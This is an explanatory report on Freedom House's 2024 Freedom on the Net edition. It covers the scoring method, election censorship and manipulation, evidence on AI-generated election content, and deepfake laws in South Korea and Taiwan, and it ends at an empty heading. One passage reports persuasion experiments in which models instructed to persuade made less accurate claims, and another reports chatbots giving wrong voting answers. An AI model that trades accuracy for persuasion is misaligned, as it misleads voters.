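# Freedom on the Net 2024: Freedom House's Report on Elections, Manipulation and AI-Generated Content

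## What is "The Struggle for Trust Online", and how were its findings produced?

"The Struggle for Trust Online" is the 2024 edition of *Freedom on the Net*, a yearly study of human rights online by Freedom House, a US nonprofit organisation founded in 1941. Published on 16 October 2024, in a year with many national elections, it examines how governments and their supporters controlled or distorted what voters could find online. The study covered 72 countries, which account for 87 percent of the world's internet users. Funk, Vesteinsson and Baker (2024) reported that internet freedom had declined worldwide for the fourteenth year in a row, with conditions worsening in 27 of the countries studied and improving in 18.

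Most score changes were small. According to Freedom House's press release *Election Meddling and a Growing Assault on Free Expression Online* (2024), Kyrgyzstan's score fell the most, by four points on a 100-point scale, and Zambia's rose the most, by three. China and Myanmar tied for the lowest score, with 9.

Most of the report's argument concerns the 41 of its 72 countries that held or prepared for nationwide elections in the months under review. Governments there had two main ways of tilting an election online. One was technical censorship, which means blocking websites, restricting platforms or cutting internet connections. The other was content manipulation, which means shaping online discussion by deceptive or covert methods, such as paid commenters, bots or fake news sites. Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, can help with content manipulation, though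 campaigns also use it openly.

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that someone made or altered with AI, whether or not they meant to deceive. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they didn't. Provenance records and watermarks are information or signals in a file that show where it came from, or that AI made it. "The Struggle for Trust Online" uses "information integrity" to mean an information environment that is reliable, diverse and trustworthy.

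### How a country gets its score

*Freedom on the Net* scores each country from 0 (least free) to 100 (most free) by adding up its points on 21 questions. Freedom House's *Methodology Questions* (2024) lists the questions in three groups.

| Group | Questions | Points | Typical matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Obstacles to access | 5 | 25 | Cost, infrastructure, shutdowns |
| B. Limits on content | 8 | 35 | Blocking, forced deletion, self-censorship, manipulation |
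| C. Violations of user rights | 8 | 40 | Arrests, surveillance, violence, hacking |

A country with a total of 70 or more is rated Free, 40 to 69 Partly Free, and 39 or less Not Free. Each question is worth between three and six points. The researcher also uses nearly a hundred subquestions as a guide to what to consider under each question, but these are not scored.

Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology* describes how the scores for the 2024 edition were produced. Staff recruited at least one researcher or organisation for each country and trained them in the method. Each contributor wrote a full narrative report and proposed a score for every question. The contributors then attended regional review meetings, where participants criticised and adjusted the draft scores against common coding guidelines. Finally, Freedom House staff edited the reports and reviewed all the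 scores again to make sure they were comparable across countries. More than 95 analysts and advisers took part.

Two of the 21 questions relate most directly to AI-generated falsehoods, and each is worth four points. B5 asks whether the government or other powerful actors control or manipulate online sources of information. B7 asks whether the online information landscape lacks diversity and reliability.

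Suppose an imaginary country has a total of 74, including three points on B5 and three on B7, and its ruling party floods social media with deepfakes of its rivals before an election. Under B5, the author would consider whether officials covertly use people or automated systems to amplify smear campaigns, and whether coordinated disinformation has a significant impact on public debate. Under B7, the author would consider whether misinformation undermines access to credible sources. No question or subquestion is about synthetic media in elections. If the author took one point off each answer, the country would drop to 72 and stay Free. If the author took off all six points, it would drop to 68 and no longer be Free. A country can lose at most eight points on the two questions together, or fewer if it already scores badly on them.

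A two-point drop matters on this index, since the largest fall of the year was four points. A wave of deepfakes could well put a country among the year's decliners, but the total score would not show whether the cause was deepfakes or more human commenters hired by the ruling party. Deepfakes might also affect other questions indirectly. B2 covers forced deletion of content and C2 covers criminal penalties for online speech, each worth four points, so a heavy-handed law against deepfakes could lower a country's score as much as the deepfakes themselves.

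The 2024 checklist mentions artificial intelligence by name only once, in a subquestion on surveillance. Freedom House has since revised the wording so that B5 covers systems that "generate" favoured narratives as well as amplify them, and a subquestion under B3 covers laws that make generative AI systems restrict content. The points for both questions are unchanged.

### Where the AI findings and the election counts come from

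The edition's statements about AI and elections therefore come from qualitative analysis, not from the index scores. According to Freedom House's *Acknowledgements* (2024), the main essay drew on the country reports, desk research, interviews, roundtables, and the work of media and civil society groups. The best-known AI finding, that generative AI did not yet seem to have made influence operations much more effective, rests on outside investigations of this kind. Funk and colleagues also acknowledged "a major research gap" in detecting these operations and identifying their use of AI. The finding is thus a judgement based on the limited evidence available in 2024, and no index score confirms or contradicts it.

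The essay also relies heavily on counts, which are easy to over-read. For example, it reports that progovernment commentators manipulated online information in "at least 21 of the 41" election countries. This count appears to draw on a companion dataset, Freedom House's *Key Internet Controls 2024* (2024), which records only whether researchers observed each of nine forms of control in a country. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, in *Amid global decline in internet freedom, Pakistan classified as not free*, listed eight controls and reported that seven were observed in Pakistan, including the use of progovernment commentators.

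Each country counts once toward the 21, whether it has a few dozen paid commenters or thousands. The count does not measure how many people saw the material, whether it changed any votes, or whether anyone used AI to make it. As worded, it also leaves out manipulation by opposition parties and foreign states unless progovernment commentators were active too. In Taiwan, influencers spread false claims of vote rigging that mirrored a campaign from China, but that alone would not put Taiwan among the 21. The figure is "at least" 21 because undetected covert campaigns cannot appear in the data.

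The finding that voters faced technical censorship in 25 of 41 countries also needs careful reading. The press release places this censorship "during electoral periods". The essay's broader description seems safer. It covers countries with an upcoming election whose governments blocked political, social or religious websites, restricted platforms or cut connections. According to the essay, the censorship often began well before the campaign.

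The coverage period further limits the findings, because the edition assesses only events from June 2023 to May 2024. That includes the votes in Taiwan, Pakistan, Indonesia and South Africa, but not Venezuela's presidential election in July 2024 or the US election in November, which came three weeks after publication. The essay also describes some later events: Venezuela's blocking of Signal and X after the July vote; Meta's closure in August 2024 of CrowdTangle, a tool for following content on Facebook and Instagram; and a Brazilian judge's order that month to block X. These events support the essay's argument, but the scores don't cover them. The essay discusses only the run-up to the US election, so this edition is not evidence of what AI did or failed to do in that vote.

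### Expert judgement and funders

The scores depend on people's judgement, and another expert might have given different ones. *Freedom in the World 2024 Methodology* (2024), which covers Freedom House's older index of political rights and civil liberties, acknowledges that "an element of subjectivity is unavoidable". That index relies on much the same remedy as Freedom on the Net, regional review meetings with staff making the final decisions. Such review is a decent check on one author's quirks but a weaker one on assumptions the whole group shares. Outsiders also have limited means of checking the authors, because the researchers for 25 of the 72 countries, including China, India, Russia and Taiwan, chose to remain anonymous, with good reason in repressive countries.

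A one-point change in a country's score, or a one-point gap between two countries, could easily be an artefact of who did the scoring. This matters for the headline tally of 27 declines and 18 gains, which counts a one-point drop the same as Kyrgyzstan's four-point drop. It matters much less for the facts in the country reports, such as whether a government blocked a particular news site in a particular week, because those facts don't depend on the scoring.

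A deeper objection concerns how the index defines freedom. *The politics of internet freedom rankings* (Lokot and Wijermars, 2023), a peer-reviewed article, starts from the premise that internet freedom "remains in the eyes of the beholder". The checklist gives some support to this view, since allotting six points to control over connectivity and four to manipulation of information is a choice about what matters. The subject of the 2024 edition makes the problem sharper, because a country can lose points under B7 for false posts and under B2 for an order to delete them. Freedom House settles such conflicts by international human rights standards, under which a restriction on speech must be necessary and proportionate. This position is defensible and widely held, but someone who thought voters needed more protection from falsehood would rank some countries differently.

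The 2024 funders were the US State Department's Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Dutch Postcode Lottery, Google, Verizon, the Internet Society and the New York Community Trust. The study therefore rated two governments that helped pay for it and assessed an industry that includes two of its corporate funders. Freedom House's *Report Launch* (2024) shows another tie to the US government, advertising a keynote by Eileen Donahoe, the US special envoy for digital freedom.

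Freedom House says it is "committed to editorial independence" and solely responsible for the content. That statement proves little by itself, but the way the report was produced is stronger evidence. For example, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom wrote the report on the Netherlands, which entered the index in 2024 with the sixth-highest score, and the outside advisers ranged from the libertarian Cato Institute to the digital rights group Access Now. The report also criticises politicians and governments in its funders' part of the world, faulting senior Republicans in the US Congress for pressuring disinformation researchers and France for blocking TikTok in New Caledonia.

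The essay's treatment of companies is harder to interpret. It names Meta and X when it criticises cuts in researchers' access to data, and Telegram when it criticises lax moderation. It mentions Google's YouTube only as a service that Belarus restricted and that independent Russian media used. When it criticises chatbots for wrong answers about voting, it refers only to "major tech companies". These differences may reflect which firms changed their policies that year. The published material doesn't show that a funder influenced any score or wording, but the outside reviewers could not have ruled this out, because Freedom House staff made the final decisions.

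### The loss of US funding

*Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that the US government funded a substantial part of *Freedom on the Net* for years. In 2025 the Trump administration cut the State Department's democracy and internet freedom projects, and Freedom House laid off many of its staff. Freedom House's *Acknowledgements* (2026) for its older index, *Freedom in the World*, state that the index used "no government sourced funds", but *Freedom on the Net* still lists the Dutch foreign ministry among its funders.

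The cuts changed how Freedom House produced the study. The 2025 edition still covered all 72 countries, but staff took over the initial research and scoring from country authors. They consulted independent experts on the scores for a majority of countries, and replaced the full narrative reports with summaries, which outside experts checked for only some countries. *Freedom on the Net 2026* (Vesteinsson, 2026) announced a pause in coverage of 34 countries. Freedom House chose the remaining 38 to include a range of regions, regime types and forms of internet control. At the launch, Vesteinsson said these 38 countries had about 71 percent of the world's internet users (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet*).

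The break in funding is a poor test of the funding objection, even though the US score fell by three points in the 2025 edition. Freedom House attributed the fall to new restrictions on civic space, and the government that imposed them also withdrew the money.

Comparisons over time need more care from here on. Conditions worsened in 16 of 38 countries in 2026, or 42 percent, against 27 of 72, or 38 percent, in 2024. That looks like a faster decline, but the 38 are a hand-picked group and the difference could come entirely from which countries stayed in. A fairer comparison would follow the same 38 countries through each edition. The 2024 authors took this sort of precaution when they left the newcomers Chile and the Netherlands out of their long-run average for limits on content. Even a matched comparison crosses the change in who proposed the scores, and staff in one office may judge more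 consistently across countries than local authors did while knowing less about each. (Anyone going back before 2019 must also turn the scale around, because until then a high score meant less freedom.)

Raw counts are the hardest figures to compare between editions. The 2024 edition reported that people had been physically attacked or killed over their online activities in at least 43 countries, a record. The study now covers 38 countries, so later editions cannot match that count even if conditions worsen.

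## What did the report find about AI-generated content in elections, and has that finding held?

Generative AI was a minor part of the online interference that Funk and colleagues described in the elections of 2023 and 2024. Governments imposed technical censorship in at least 25 of the 41 election countries, and progovernment commentators covertly manipulated online discussion in at least 21. Neither depends on generative AI. Complete shutdowns were the rarest form of censorship, and blocking websites was the most common. Blocking let authorities hide reports of corruption or voting irregularities while leaving friendly material online. Cambodian officials, for example, ordered internet providers to block independent news sites a week before the July 2023 vote.

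Manipulating content didn't require AI either. Political leaders increasingly paid influencers and public relations firms to spread their messages, which made it easier to deny involvement. Unlike anonymous accounts, influencers also have followers who already trust them. Other campaigns ran networks of bots (automated accounts) or built fake websites that imitated real news outlets, often working alongside state-aligned media and sincere supporters. One company's countermeasures were less effective once a story had spread across several platforms. In Taiwan, influencers who normally posted about fashion and makeup repeated false claims of vote rigging before the January 2024 election. Before Serbia's December 2023 elections, progovernment tabloids published a fake video that purported to show the opposition buying votes. The essay attributes neither falsehood to AI.

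### What people used AI for

The essay's AI cases range from covert propaganda to protest. In Rwanda, a network of accounts used AI-generated text and pictures to promote President Paul Kagame ahead of the July 2024 vote. In several elections, chatbots from major tech companies gave wrong or partly wrong answers about how to register or vote by mail. These errors were unintentional, but they could still cause someone to miss a deadline and be unable to vote.

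Some candidates used AI openly. Prabowo Subianto, who won Indonesia's presidency, campaigned with an AI-generated avatar that presented him as a cuddly cat lover. It helped draw attention away from credible allegations that he had committed human rights abuses as a military commander. In Argentina's 2023 runoff, both Javier Milei and Sergio Massa used AI-generated memes. Massa's side also posted an altered video in which Milei appeared to discuss a private market for human organs, to mock an earlier remark of his.

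Opposition groups used AI to get around repression. Pakistan's former prime minister Imran Khan was in prison during the February 2024 campaign, so his party held virtual rallies where an AI avatar delivered speeches he had written in his cell. Users reported trouble getting online during the rallies. In Belarus, the opposition created an AI-generated candidate, Yas Gaspadar, and joked that he could speak freely to voters without risking arrest. Tallies of "AI use in elections" that include these two cases therefore cover more than disinformation.

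### The "minimal impact" judgement

Funk and colleagues wrote that generative AI did not yet seem to have "dramatically enhanced" the impact of influence operations, and that AI-assisted disinformation had had "a minimal impact on electoral outcomes". The second claim can more easily be true, because an operation can become cheaper, larger and more convincing without changing who wins.

The most specific support came from OpenAI, which reported in May 2024 that it had disrupted operations linked to China, Iran, Israel and Russia. The operators had used ChatGPT as one part of otherwise conventional campaigns and had gained little reach or engagement. Funk and colleagues added that governments and the firms they hire need time to adopt a new technique. OpenAI's report is useful evidence because the company can see what its users do and outsiders can't. But the company has an interest in reporting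 that misuse of its product had little effect, and it could report only the operations it caught. Its figures would also leave out anyone running a downloadable model on their own computers.

The essay also cites the European Digital Media Observatory, an independently run network set up by the EU. It found that generative AI featured in only about 4 percent of the false and misleading narratives it detected in June 2024, the month of the European Parliament elections. This is decent evidence that European fact-checkers were mostly dealing with older kinds of falsehood, but it is little help in judging the effect of AI content, because it counts narratives rather than the people who saw them. Suppose fact-checkers detect 100 false stories, four of which use AI. If one AI video reaches five million people and the other 99 stories reach 10,000 each, the AI stories account for 84 percent of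 the total audience. Even those audience figures would not show how many viewers believed the video or voted differently because of it.

The 4 percent figure may also be too low, because AI-written text has no visible sign of its origin and fact-checkers can easily log it as ordinary text. This is part of the research gap that Funk and colleagues acknowledged, which platforms had widened by cutting researchers' access to data.

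The previous year's edition, *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), sounded more alarmed, warning that AI-generated images, audio and text were making the truth easier to distort. According to Context's *AI supercharges disinformation and censorship, report warns*, that edition found that people had used generative AI to distort information on political or social issues in at least 16 countries between June 2022 and May 2023, probably an undercount. The 2024 essay gives no equivalent number, only saying that people "frequently" used AI to create false and misleading content, so a reader can't tell from the two editions whether the practice spread. The 16 countries also can't be compared with the 21 that had progovernment commentators, because the 16 were not limited to countries with elections. The 2024 judgement doesn't contradict the 2023 count, because it was about the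 effect of AI-generated content rather than how many countries it was used in.

### Other evidence from the 2024 elections

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reached a similar conclusion in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. For all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in 2024 elections, they judged whether the people responsible had meant to deceive, and they estimated what each deceptive item would have cost to make without AI.

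Half of the cases, 39, involved no deceptive intent. These included parody, chatbot errors and candidates who openly used AI, such as a Californian with laryngitis who typed messages for a clone of his voice to read out. Of the 22 cases in which candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, 19 seemed intended to improve the campaign's materials rather than to mislead. Of the 39 deceptive cases, four were financial scams and the other 35 were attempts at political deception worldwide. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a voice actor, video editor or Photoshop expert could have produced similar content for a few hundred dollars at most. They also cited a US count by the News Literacy Project, in which "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or staging, appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content.

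Their more basic argument is that people tend to accept falsehoods that fit what they already believe, so additional falsehoods mostly reach partisans who didn't need convincing. On this view, better AI won't change much, because the hard part of an influence operation is getting people to see and accept the material.

The cost comparison is persuasive for a single fake video but weaker for mass production. At $300 each, a thousand versions of a video for different audiences would cost $300,000 without AI and very little with it. Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that somebody still has to distribute them, so the disagreement is about whether AI helps with distribution too.

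Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, objected that nobody had the data to settle the matter. Their team at New York University spent months building an archive of AI use in political communications and found only 71 examples. They asked political consultants for material but received very little. They also manually searched the political ads in Meta's and Google's public archives for a small "digitally created" label, because the downloadable data didn't record which ads carried it. Researchers at Purdue University, who included posts by ordinary users, found just under 500 examples going back to 2017, which was still far from a representative sample.

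Brennen and colleagues agreed that the worst predictions hadn't come true and that there was no sign of widespread AI deception in the US general election, but they thought it was too early to declare that AI had not been a problem. Their objection weakens claims about how common AI content was more than it weakens the argument from demand, which doesn't depend on the size of the database. It also matters more for content that journalists could easily have missed, such as ten thousand AI-written comments, than for a fake video that transformed a presidential race, which they would probably have noticed.

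Those comments are closer to what Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) heard in their interviews for *Generative Propaganda*. They spoke to 72 people in Taiwan and India for a total of 64 hours. In Taiwan, around the time of the January 2024 election, they interviewed fact-checkers, officials and others who track manipulation. In India, just after the 2024 election, they also interviewed influencers, consultants and advertisers who make political content. They sorted AI depictions of politicians by whether the use of AI was obvious and whether the depiction was flattering.

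| | Obvious AI | Hidden AI |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes the politician | "Soft fake": India's prime minister as a dancing rapper | "Auth fake": a candidate's authorised speech, dubbed into other languages |
| Attacks the politician | "Deep roast": opposition leaders' faces in a Bollywood scene | "Deepfake": a speech altered to add controversial statements |

Prabowo's avatar is a soft fake by this definition. The interviewees had expected mainly deepfakes but saw relatively few. Indian creators wanted to persuade, and they often made their use of AI obvious because a deceptive video could bring a defamation case or ruin an account they had spent years building. One consultant said his team deliberately made a candidate's image cartoonish because viewers who liked the message didn't care whether the picture was real.

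The interviews also describe how AI helps campaigns distribute content. An Indian influencer explained that people notice a paid campaign when every account posts the same caption, and that ChatGPT varied the captions enough to avoid this. Taiwanese interviewees said operators used AI to work in several languages and to move from text into video, which is harder for fact-checkers to trace. AI can therefore help a campaign reach people partly by making the campaign harder to detect, which is a reason to be wary of any low count of detected AI content, including the 4 percent.

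Interviews can't show how common these practices were or whether they worked, and creators have reasons to play down deception. Still, Daepp and colleagues plausibly suggest that deepfakes were scarce in 2024 because legal and reputational risks restrained local campaigns and influencers. Those risks do little to restrain anonymous accounts or operators abroad.

### Does the judgement still hold?

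The report's judgement about election results has held so far, in that none of the later evidence here links AI content to a changed result. But later evidence contradicts the impression that AI is marginal to campaigning, at least in the United States.

Freedom House's later work suggests wider use. Vesteinsson and Baker (2025), in *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet*, reported that AI had made influence operations cheaper and more efficient. Before Ghana's December 2024 election, bots posted messages written with ChatGPT to promote the governing New Patriotic Party, which lost. After a terrorist attack in Kashmir in April 2025, government-linked influencers and commenters in India and Pakistan posted so much inflammatory AI-generated content that it drowned out reliable news. This didn't happen during an election, but the same methods would work in a campaign. Vesteinsson and Baker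 also found that scores on B5, the index question on manipulation, had fallen more than those on any other question over 15 years. AI can't be the main cause of that decline, because most of those years came before ChatGPT.

A case from October 2026 fits the 2024 account less well. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI detected and stopped. The operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write copy for them, and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said that legitimate outlets had published some of this work. The operations OpenAI reported in May 2024 had struggled to find any audience, whereas this one used real publications to reach their existing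 readers. It is not known whether it changed those readers' opinions.

The sharpest change is in American political advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) tracked television and online ads made or enhanced with AI. By May 2026 the project had found 33, with about $20 million spent on them. By early September it had found 164, with just under $80 million spent, and 69 percent of them carried no AI disclaimer. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reported 220 ads and more than $137 million in spending as of October, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. After the vote, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put total spending at over 3,000 times the 2024 level, with 90 percent of the ads coming from Republican-affiliated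 groups.

Closer tracking might explain some of that increase, but surely not most of it. The AI ads that trackers identified still made up less than 3 percent of political ad spending for the cycle, which had passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). The trackers certainly missed some AI ads, since no federal rule requires a disclaimer.

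Many of these ads also fall somewhere between obvious and hidden uses of AI. In Texas, the National Republican Senatorial Committee released an AI-generated video of the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico reading his own years-old social media posts. Talarico had written the words but never recorded them, and the label "AI Generated" appeared in tiny letters in a corner. Another group, Citizens for Sanity, ran six AI-made ads mocking him. PolitiFact reported that in one of them a lifelike Talarico proclaimed that Jesus was "a radical feminist". The magazine The American Prospect observed that campaigns in 2024 feared a public backlash if they used AI, and that public objections had since become less of a deterrent. If so, one of the restraints that Daepp and colleagues identified has weakened, and the scarcity of deepfakes in 2024 is a poor guide to how common they will be in later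 elections.

Fakes can also do harm by discrediting real evidence, an effect known as the liar's dividend. Adam Rose of the Starling Lab, which works on the authenticity of digital records, told The American Prospect that people had dismissed as fake some genuine videos of Alex Pretti, who later died in an encounter with immigration officers in Minneapolis. A count of AI-generated items does not measure this harm, because the disputed videos were real.

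Chatbots have also become a more important source of election information. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, cited by Xinhua, one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and about twice as many had already received election details from an AI search summary. Wrong answers like those Funk and colleagues noted in 2024 would now reach far more people. Accuracy has improved somewhat. In tests between February and August 2026, Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, found that popular chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories. But most of the chatbots could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had produced it themselves.

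Two large experiments published in 2025 suggest that conversation may be a more powerful use of AI than fake video. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training and instructing a model to persuade made it considerably more effective but its claims less accurate. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for a candidate. Before the 2024 US election, likely Trump voters who talked to a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved about four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved about ten points.

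These effects are large for political persuasion, and they are evidence that AI can change minds. But the participants had agreed to a sustained conversation with a chatbot, which a campaign would struggle to arrange with millions of uninterested voters. The experiments also measured attitudes rather than votes, and they don't show that an AI-made attack ad works any better than an ordinary one.

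AI-generated content can persuade some voters without changing an election's result. Suppose an AI-generated video reaches 20 percent of voters in a two-candidate race and causes one in 200 of those viewers to switch sides. The video would change the margin by 0.2 percentage points, enough to decide only a very close contest and far too little for an ordinary opinion poll to detect. Minimal impact on outcomes was therefore the most likely finding in 2024, even if some of the content changed votes. To measure the effect better, researchers would need to know who saw a particular item and how similar people voted without seeing it, and nobody has published that for any of the elections discussed here.

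## How did governments and platforms respond, and which responses did the report approve?

Governments in more than half of the 41 election countries took steps to make online information more reliable. Funk and colleagues judged those steps by four criteria:

- The authorities were transparent about how they made decisions.
- They involved local civil society in a meaningful way.
- An independent body carried out the measure, under democratic oversight.
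- The measure met international human rights standards.

All four criteria concern whether a measure protects people's rights, not whether it reduces falsehood or helps voters find accurate information. A scheme could meet all four and have no effect because hardly anyone had heard of it. A crackdown might remove many lies, along with true reports, while failing all four.

Funk and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't establish which measures worked. A fact-checking project that succeeds in an established democracy may fail where the state controls online media, so results in one country are a poor guide to results in another. Several policies were too new to assess. Many were voluntary or opaque, which made their enforcement hard to track, and researchers had lost much of the data needed to trace how false content spreads. So when they called South Africa, the EU and Taiwan the most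 promising examples, they meant that measures there largely met the four criteria. They didn't score countries on each criterion, so readers have to infer from the descriptions where other countries fell short.

### Deciding which posts to remove

South Africa's electoral commission and the nonprofit Media Monitoring Africa led a complaints portal called Real411 for the May 2024 election. Suppose a voter sees a post claiming that a named election commissioner has rigged the vote, as many posts did about the commissioner Janet Love. The complaint would go through these steps:

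1. The voter reports the post on the portal. It accepts complaints about false information, harassment, hate speech and incitement to violence.
2. Media, legal and technology experts compare the post with a narrow definition of the relevant category.
3. If the post fits the definition, the commission can refer it to the Electoral Court, which decides whether it broke election law. The commission can also send it to the platform, which applies its own terms of service, or to news media, which can debunk it.

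Under this procedure, the experts and the commission don't delete anything themselves. That is an important safeguard in this case, because otherwise the commission would be ruling on an attack on one of its own members.

DFRLab's *Lessons learned from South Africa's 2024 elections* (2024) reports that complaints to the Real411 portal rose roughly six-fold during the election period, though this could reflect more falsehoods, better publicity or both. Media Monitoring Africa (2024) published an account of the trends in July, including a section on vote-rigging claims, which is the kind of openness the first criterion calls for. But Freedom House's later country report, *South Africa*, describes a surge of false claims during and after the vote. It cites research that the uMkhonto weSizwe Party, which won 14 percent of the vote, used paid commentators to push unfounded claims of irregularities.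 Real411 didn't stop this, and nobody knows how much worse it would have been without the portal.

In Indonesia, officials made similar decisions. Before the February 2024 election, the election oversight agency, the communications regulator and the national police set up a joint desk to identify "illegal" content and ask platforms to remove it. One reported motive was frustration that companies had not acted on complaints in 2019. Funk and colleagues objected that the desk was opaque and that no independent court made the decisions. The definitions of illegal content were also broad, and the regulator had already used them against LGBT+ content, criticism of Islam and support for self-determination in Papua.

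India's Election Commission, which is relatively independent, declined to strengthen a weak voluntary code it had agreed with platforms in 2019, and enforced it inconsistently. The more partisan Ministry of Information and Broadcasting stepped in. On its orders in early 2024, X and Instagram stopped users in India from seeing accounts linked to a farmers' protest movement. These accounts were criticising the government, which is different from spreading falsehoods about the election.

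Brazil is a harder case because courts made the decisions. In February 2024 the Superior Electoral Court required platforms to immediately remove posts that could undermine the election and were "notoriously false", "seriously out of context" or an immediate threat to election officials. Platforms that did not comply faced escalating penalties. Funk and colleagues accepted that such posts can do real harm, but thought the vague categories and tight deadlines would lead companies to remove too much. They also wanted the court to publish more of its legal reasoning.

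Funk and colleagues were much more critical of the Supreme Court's order in August 2024 to block X after the company refused to restrict certain far-right accounts. They objected that the order cut off millions of people who had done nothing wrong. It also threatened fines for anyone who used a VPN (software that can get around blocks) to reach the site. X was still blocked when Brazilians voted in the first round of municipal elections on 6 October. The court restored access two days later, after the block had led X to comply with its orders, pay fines and name a legal representative. In June 2025 the Supreme Court went further and ruled that platforms could be liable for some illegal posts even without a prior court order, which gives companies another reason to remove posts that might be illegal.

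### Answering false claims instead of removing them

Cofacts, Taiwan's best-known fact-checking project, publishes replies to false messages without removing them. People submit claims from social media or messaging apps, and professional fact-checkers and volunteers can answer. One message warned that anyone who mentioned the presidential election on Facebook, the messaging app Line or by phone after midnight on 3 January would be fined NT$500,000. A contributor called MrOrz marked it as misinformation. The reply explained that the message mixed up two old rules, one against campaigning on polling day and one against publishing polls in the ten days before it, and linked to the election commission's pages.

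Anyone can check that reasoning, and Cofacts licenses its content for others to reuse. The project easily meets the criteria, partly because it cannot silence anyone, but its reach is limited. Funk and colleagues noted that disproving a claim takes far longer than inventing one, and that fact-checks don't always change behaviour and are unlikely to convince people who distrust independent media.

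Groups in other countries tried to bring fact-checking to more people. In India, more than 50 fact-checking groups and publishers formed the Shakti Collective, which translated fact-checks into the country's many languages and looked for deepfakes. Mexico's electoral institute ran a WhatsApp assistant called Ines, which answered questions about voting and passed suspicious items to fact-checkers.

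### Two laws on deepfakes

Regulators in at least 11 of the 41 election countries issued rules or guidance on generative AI in campaigns. Some prohibited particular uses, such as impersonation, and others required labels. Funk and colleagues considered Taiwan's law more proportionate than South Korea's ban.

From 90 days before an election until election day, South Korea bans AI-generated sounds, images and videos that are made for election campaigning and are "difficult to distinguish from reality". Offenders can receive up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won (up to about $39,000). According to Open Net Korea's *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025), the ban applies even if the content is true, the person shown has consented and the video is labelled. People who only share such content can also be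 punished. Before the 90 days begin, realistic AI material is legal if it is labelled.

Lawmakers at first leaned towards allowing labelled AI content throughout the campaign. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026) reports that they changed their minds after one member argued that fake videos were too hard to define and too easy to abuse. The ban took effect on 29 January 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns from the 29th*, so it covered only the last 72 days before the April vote.

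Taiwan's presidential election act, as published by Taipei City Government, lets candidates seek the removal of deepfakes of themselves. The deepfake must show the candidate saying or doing something they didn't, convincingly enough for others to believe it. From the official election notice until the day before the vote, a candidate can pay the police to examine a suspected deepfake. If the police confirm it, the candidate sends the findings to the broadcaster or platform, which has two days to stop showing the material or restrict access to it. A company that doesn't comply faces a fine of NT$200,000 to NT$10 million (very roughly US$6,000 to US$300,000). The same procedure applies to legislative and local elections.

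*Freedom on the Net 2024* described only this procedure. The same act also makes it a crime to try to affect an election by spreading falsehoods that could harm others or the public. The maximum sentence is five years, or seven if the offender uses a deepfake of a candidate, which equals South Korea's maximum. Taiwan's law is still narrower because the offence requires a harmful falsehood, but the difference in severity is smaller than the report's account suggests.

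The laws can be compared by how each would treat two kinds of video a month before a vote. In one, a candidate uses a clearly labelled, realistic avatar of herself to read out her actual policies. In the other, a rival's supporter mocks the candidate with an AI video of her promising to sell the town's parks.

| Video | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate's realistic, labelled avatar | Illegal | Almost certainly legal |
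| Mocking video that looks real | Illegal, even with a label | Removable if she applies and police confirm it; possibly a crime |
| Mocking video that is obviously fake | Legal under the deepfake ban | Outside the deepfake rules |

The candidate's avatar is illegal in South Korea because it is realistic and she is using it to campaign. Lawmakers intended this result. Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, Deepfakes Like 'AI Yoon Seok-yeol' Banned* gives the avatar that Yoon Suk Yeol used in his successful 2022 presidential campaign as an example of what the amendment would prohibit. A similar law in Pakistan could have criminalised the speeches by Imran Khan's avatar. In Taiwan, only the candidate could ask for the avatar's removal, and she has no reason to. If the avatar were used to spread harmful lies about her rival, the general offence of spreading election falsehoods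 could still apply.

Whether the mocking video is legal depends on how easily viewers could mistake it for real. South Korea's National Election Commission told internet companies in April 2025 that "even a slight possibility of misunderstanding" breaks the law, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*. The supporter might argue that the video was only an opinion, since the commission's casebook on election law, *정치관계법 사례예시집* (2026), excludes simple expressions of opinion from "campaigning". But that defence would be weak for a video meant to make her lose.

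In Taiwan the supporter would have a better defence against prosecution. Keelung City Government's *選舉假訊息之相關處罰規定* (2019), a guide to the penalties for election falsehoods, explains that to convict, courts require invented concrete facts and "actual malice", which broadly means knowing a claim is false or not caring whether it is. The guide predates the deepfake penalty, but the basic offence is the same. A video that exaggerates her real policy on parks might well pass as comment, but one that invents a secret deal with a developer probably wouldn't.

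### How the deepfake laws worked in practice

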